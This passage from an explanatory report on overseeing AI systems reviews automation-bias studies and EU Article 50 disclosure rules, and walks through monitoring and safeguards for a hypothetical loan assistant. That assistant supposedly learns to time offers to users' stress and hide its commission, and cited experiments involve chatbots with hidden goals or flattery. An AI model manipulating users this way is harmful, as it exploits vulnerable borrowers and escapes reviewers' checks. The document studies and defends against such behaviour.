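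That knowledge did not change how often they followed the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues report that the professionals followed it in 55% of cases whether or not the model was biased, which is only slightly more than chance with two candidates to choose from. Although they seemed largely to ignore the model, it still changed the overall results. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. With a fair model this preference disappeared, and with a generic model it turned into discrimination against women.

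Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by always following the model, whichever one they had. The researchers also conclude that people overrode the fair model to suit their own prejudices. That conclusion is less certain, because in the researchers' analysis personal preferences affected choices just as much without AI. Participants had a few euros at stake, whereas a real loan officer has to answer for bad loans.

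In interviews with 13 of the participants, the professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions turned out well. A reviewer at the budgeting company would face the same conflict between fairness and their employer's interests, since every offer they block costs the company money.

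Doctors have shown much stronger automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers supplied the suggestions themselves instead of using a real product, and few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong so often.

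Training does not remove the problem. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors who had all taken a course on using AI diagnosed six cases with advice from a language model. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free advice.

Other recent trials have tested whether a doctor and an AI do better together. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether they got its opinion first or second. But they did not necessarily do better than the AI alone, as they would have if they had reliably kept its right answers and corrected its wrong ones.

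Some evidence is more favourable to oversight. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks similar to their own work, while five of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the answer and a reason to finish quickly. In a trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment were almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who had not. This suggests that the doctors did not simply copy the chatbot, but it does not show whether they checked the assessments or barely read them, or what they would have done with a wrong one.

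People seem to correct AI mistakes more often when checking is easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed annotations suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when they make checking the answer easier than doing the task alone.

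Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer also helps reduce over-reliance. Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar designs on 199 people in 2021 and found that they reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that chooses its review software by staff satisfaction may choose a less effective design. The evidence on time pressure is mixed, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists.

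A company can use the same method to measure automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a proposal to count the cases in which someone first judged correctly and then changed to the machine's wrong answer. In an invented example, a reviewer judges 100 customers' situations before seeing the loan assistant's drafts and is right about 80. If the reviewer then changes to the draft's wrong answer in 12 of those 80 cases, the rate of automation bias is 15%.

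### What each overseer of the loan assistant could notice

The company that runs the loan assistant could have all three kinds of oversight and still miss the influence, because each overseer sees different information and can stop different things.

| Overseer | Sees | Can stop |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop: an employee who approves each offer | One draft and one customer's account | That offer |
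| On the loop: a team that watches the statistics | Acceptances, timing and missed payments across all users | The timing model, if managers have given the team this power |
| In command: the managers | Revenue and the team's reports | The training on acceptances, or loan sales altogether |

Deleting the commission line raised uptake from 4 users in 100 to 6. An employee who read 100 conversations with the line and 100 without it would expect about four acceptances in the first group and six in the second. But about three times in ten, the second group would by chance contain no more acceptances than the first. In practice the employee could not even make this comparison, because only one version is in use at a time.

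A team that watches totals has a much easier task. Suppose that 5,000 new users receive an offer each week (this and the other figures below are invented). If the normal rate is $p_0=4\%$, the team can set an alarm at three standard errors above it:

$$p_0+3\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}=0.04+3\sqrt{\frac{0.0384}{5{,}000}}\approx0.048$$

If the true rate were 6%, this alarm would almost certainly go off in the first week, while ordinary variation would trigger it only about once in several hundred weeks.

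The alarm can miss a learning system that improves its timing slowly. If uptake rises by 0.1 points a week, each week looks much like the one before, but after 20 weeks the rise is two points. The team should therefore compare each week with a fixed starting period, not with the previous week. Uptake can also change because circumstances change, and the alarm does not separate this from influence. For example, more people may need loans in January than in June.

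A permanent comparison group deals with both problems. The company could send a random tenth of users the plain offer, with the commission line, at a random time. With 500 users a week in this group and 4,500 outside it, a two-percentage-point gap between the groups would be about two standard errors after one week and four after four weeks. Because seasons affect both groups equally, the comparison can still reveal slow learning, which affects only the users outside the comparison group.

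Detecting the gap helps little unless someone acts on it. An employee who rejects drafts one by one cannot change what the model has learned. The team can switch the timing model off, but may hesitate to cut revenue on its own authority. Managers have full authority, but they also answer for the revenue. The company should therefore set a limit in advance and have the timing model switch off automatically when the gap exceeds it. Only someone whose pay does not depend on loan sales should be able to turn it back on. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) similarly recommends moving from individual overseers to a system that continuously monitors outcomes.

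Reviewing single conversations can still catch problems that are visible in a transcript, such as a false deadline or an invented personal story. The employee should first look at the account and write down what they would advise and when, so that a badly timed offer stands out even in one case.

### What users have a right to know under Article 50

Users rarely have anyone who reviews their conversations on their behalf, so the AI Act relies on disclosure. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 50* page, providers must design chatbots and other interactive systems so that people learn they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The information must be clear and come no later than the first interaction.

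The article also covers machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, and notices about deepfakes, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and some AI-written texts on matters of public interest. Violations can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Providers of systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks.

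The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are not binding, but they are fairly strict about what counts as a notice. Neither a sentence in the terms and conditions nor a vague label such as "assistant" is enough on its own. The complacent team that filled in the Assessment List for the loan assistant had relied on both. One prominent notice is usually sufficient, but the Commission thinks reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings, including financial advice, companion apps and conversations with people in distress. It also warns of "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing a label because they see it so often.

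The duty to disclose interaction with AI does not cover recommender systems or tools that complete the user's text. A biased writing assistant like those in the co-writing experiments would therefore not require disclosure, even though people in those experiments rarely noticed the bias.

Where the duty applies, it requires disclosing that the system is artificial, but not what it aims to do. AI agents must also disclose the person they act for. The loan assistant could comply by writing "I am an AI system acting for the company that runs this app", without mentioning the €25. The European Commission writes that deployers of emotion recognition systems do not have to explain the systems' purpose either. The Act's definition of emotion recognition requires biometric data, such as a face or voice, so it excludes an assistant that infers worry from written messages and a bank balance.

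Users who know they are talking to a machine can allow for invented facts and avoid mistaking fluent sympathy for a friend's. To allow for a slanted choice of options, they also need to know what the machine was trained to achieve. They can know they are talking to a machine without knowing this, as when participants in Cheng and colleagues' study described a flattering chatbot as objective. The loan assistant would have to state that its owner earns €25 if the user borrows, and that training rewarded it for acceptances. It would also have to mention the timing, but the company can disclose this only if someone has looked for it, so honest disclosure depends on monitoring.

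### Labels, disclosed defaults, friction and training

Labelling a message as AI-generated does little to make it less persuasive, as Gallegos and colleagues showed with policy messages. Disclosing the message's aim works somewhat better, but not reliably. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment on choosing books, a warning and "Sponsored" labels made people better at detecting the promotion but only slightly less likely to choose a promoted book.

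Disclosure can backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with the help of advisers who had a better view. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the estimators did not discount their advice enough. A company that adds the commission line should therefore check whether the rest of the offer becomes pushier.

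People also tend to stay with a default even when they know about it. In a 2015 experiment by Loewenstein and colleagues, people filled in a hypothetical form about medical care at the end of life, with one option already selected. The researchers told some of them about the default beforehand, and told others afterwards and let them change their answers. The default still influenced both groups. One reading is that defaults do not need secrecy to work, which makes an openly disclosed default less objectionable. But it also means that disclosure does little to protect people from a harmful default. If the loan assistant pre-selects the €500 loan, it would be safer to remove the pre-selection than to tell users about it.

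Friction, meaning a deliberate delay or extra step, has better evidence behind it. Grüning and colleagues (2023) studied an app that makes people wait briefly when they open a distracting app such as Instagram, then asks whether they still want to continue. The 280 users in the study closed the distracting app 36% of the time, and over six weeks they tried to open such apps less often. In a second experiment, the option to leave mattered more than the delay or a message asking people to reflect. The users had installed the app to cut down, so friction may work less well on people who don't want to.

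For the stress-timed offer, the company could ask users who accept a loan between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. to confirm in the morning before the contract is made. Suppose that 9 users in 100 accept at night but only 5 of them confirm in the morning (invented figures). The pause would then have removed the whole effect of the timing, without anyone having to understand how that effect works. EU law already gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most loans, but withdrawing takes effort and they have to repay money they may have spent, whereas with a pause before the contract, users who do nothing don't take on the loan.

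A company can protect users by adding steps before they take on a debt, which gives them time to think. But adding steps before they can decline or cancel is obstruction, one of the most effective dark patterns in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiments.

Training people to recognise manipulation has small effects. Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) ran short videos as YouTube advertisements to teach viewers about techniques such as emotional language and false choices. Viewers became about 5% better at recognising the techniques in a short quiz soon afterwards, but the study did not measure whether anyone resisted a real attempt. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed data on games that teach similar skills and found that players mostly became more suspicious of all news, including true news.

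Sagarin and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in 2002. They taught people to tell real experts from fake ones in advertisements, and the lesson worked best after participants had seen that a misleading advertisement had fooled them personally. The budgeting app could do something similar by showing users, once a year, which offers they accepted late at night and what they paid.

Training is also limited in conversations with AI because it teaches people to recognise tactics, and experiments by Google DeepMind and by Sabour and colleagues suggest that a chatbot with a hidden goal can change decisions almost as much without them. No course can teach users to spot an option that the assistant never mentions. Short warnings during the conversation, like those Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested, seem more promising than warnings before or after the task, which failed in the co-writing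 experiments.

### Which safeguard fits which influence

| Safeguard | Influence it can reach | Evidence | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee approves each message | False deadlines, invented stories, open pressure | Mixed; weak when checking is hard, better with experts on familiar tasks | The employee approves by habit, or cannot see the effect on the user |
| A team compares totals with a control group | Learned timing, omissions, small effects on many people | Strong in principle: statistics can detect a two-point rise within weeks | Nobody has the power or the incentive to act |
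| Managers set a limit and a stop rule in advance | Anything the company measures | Little direct evidence | They raise the limit when revenue is at stake |
| AI label | Mistaking a machine for a human | Does not reduce persuasion in the available tests | Users know it is AI and assume it is neutral |
| Disclosure of commission and aims | Undisclosed sales interest | Modest reduction in the book experiment; can make advisers exaggerate more | Users do not read it, or the company does not know what its system learned |
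| Disclosed default | Pre-selected options | The default keeps most of its effect | The company treats disclosure as consent |
| Warning during the conversation | Slanted recommendations | Promising in one experiment with 150 people; warnings before or after co-writing failed | Users get used to it |
| Pause before a commitment | Stress, false urgency, impulse | Good for people who want to cut down; untested on loan offers | The company puts the delay on refusing instead |
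| Training users | Familiar, visible tactics | Small gains in recognition, little evidence on behaviour | Users distrust everything, or miss what the system left out |
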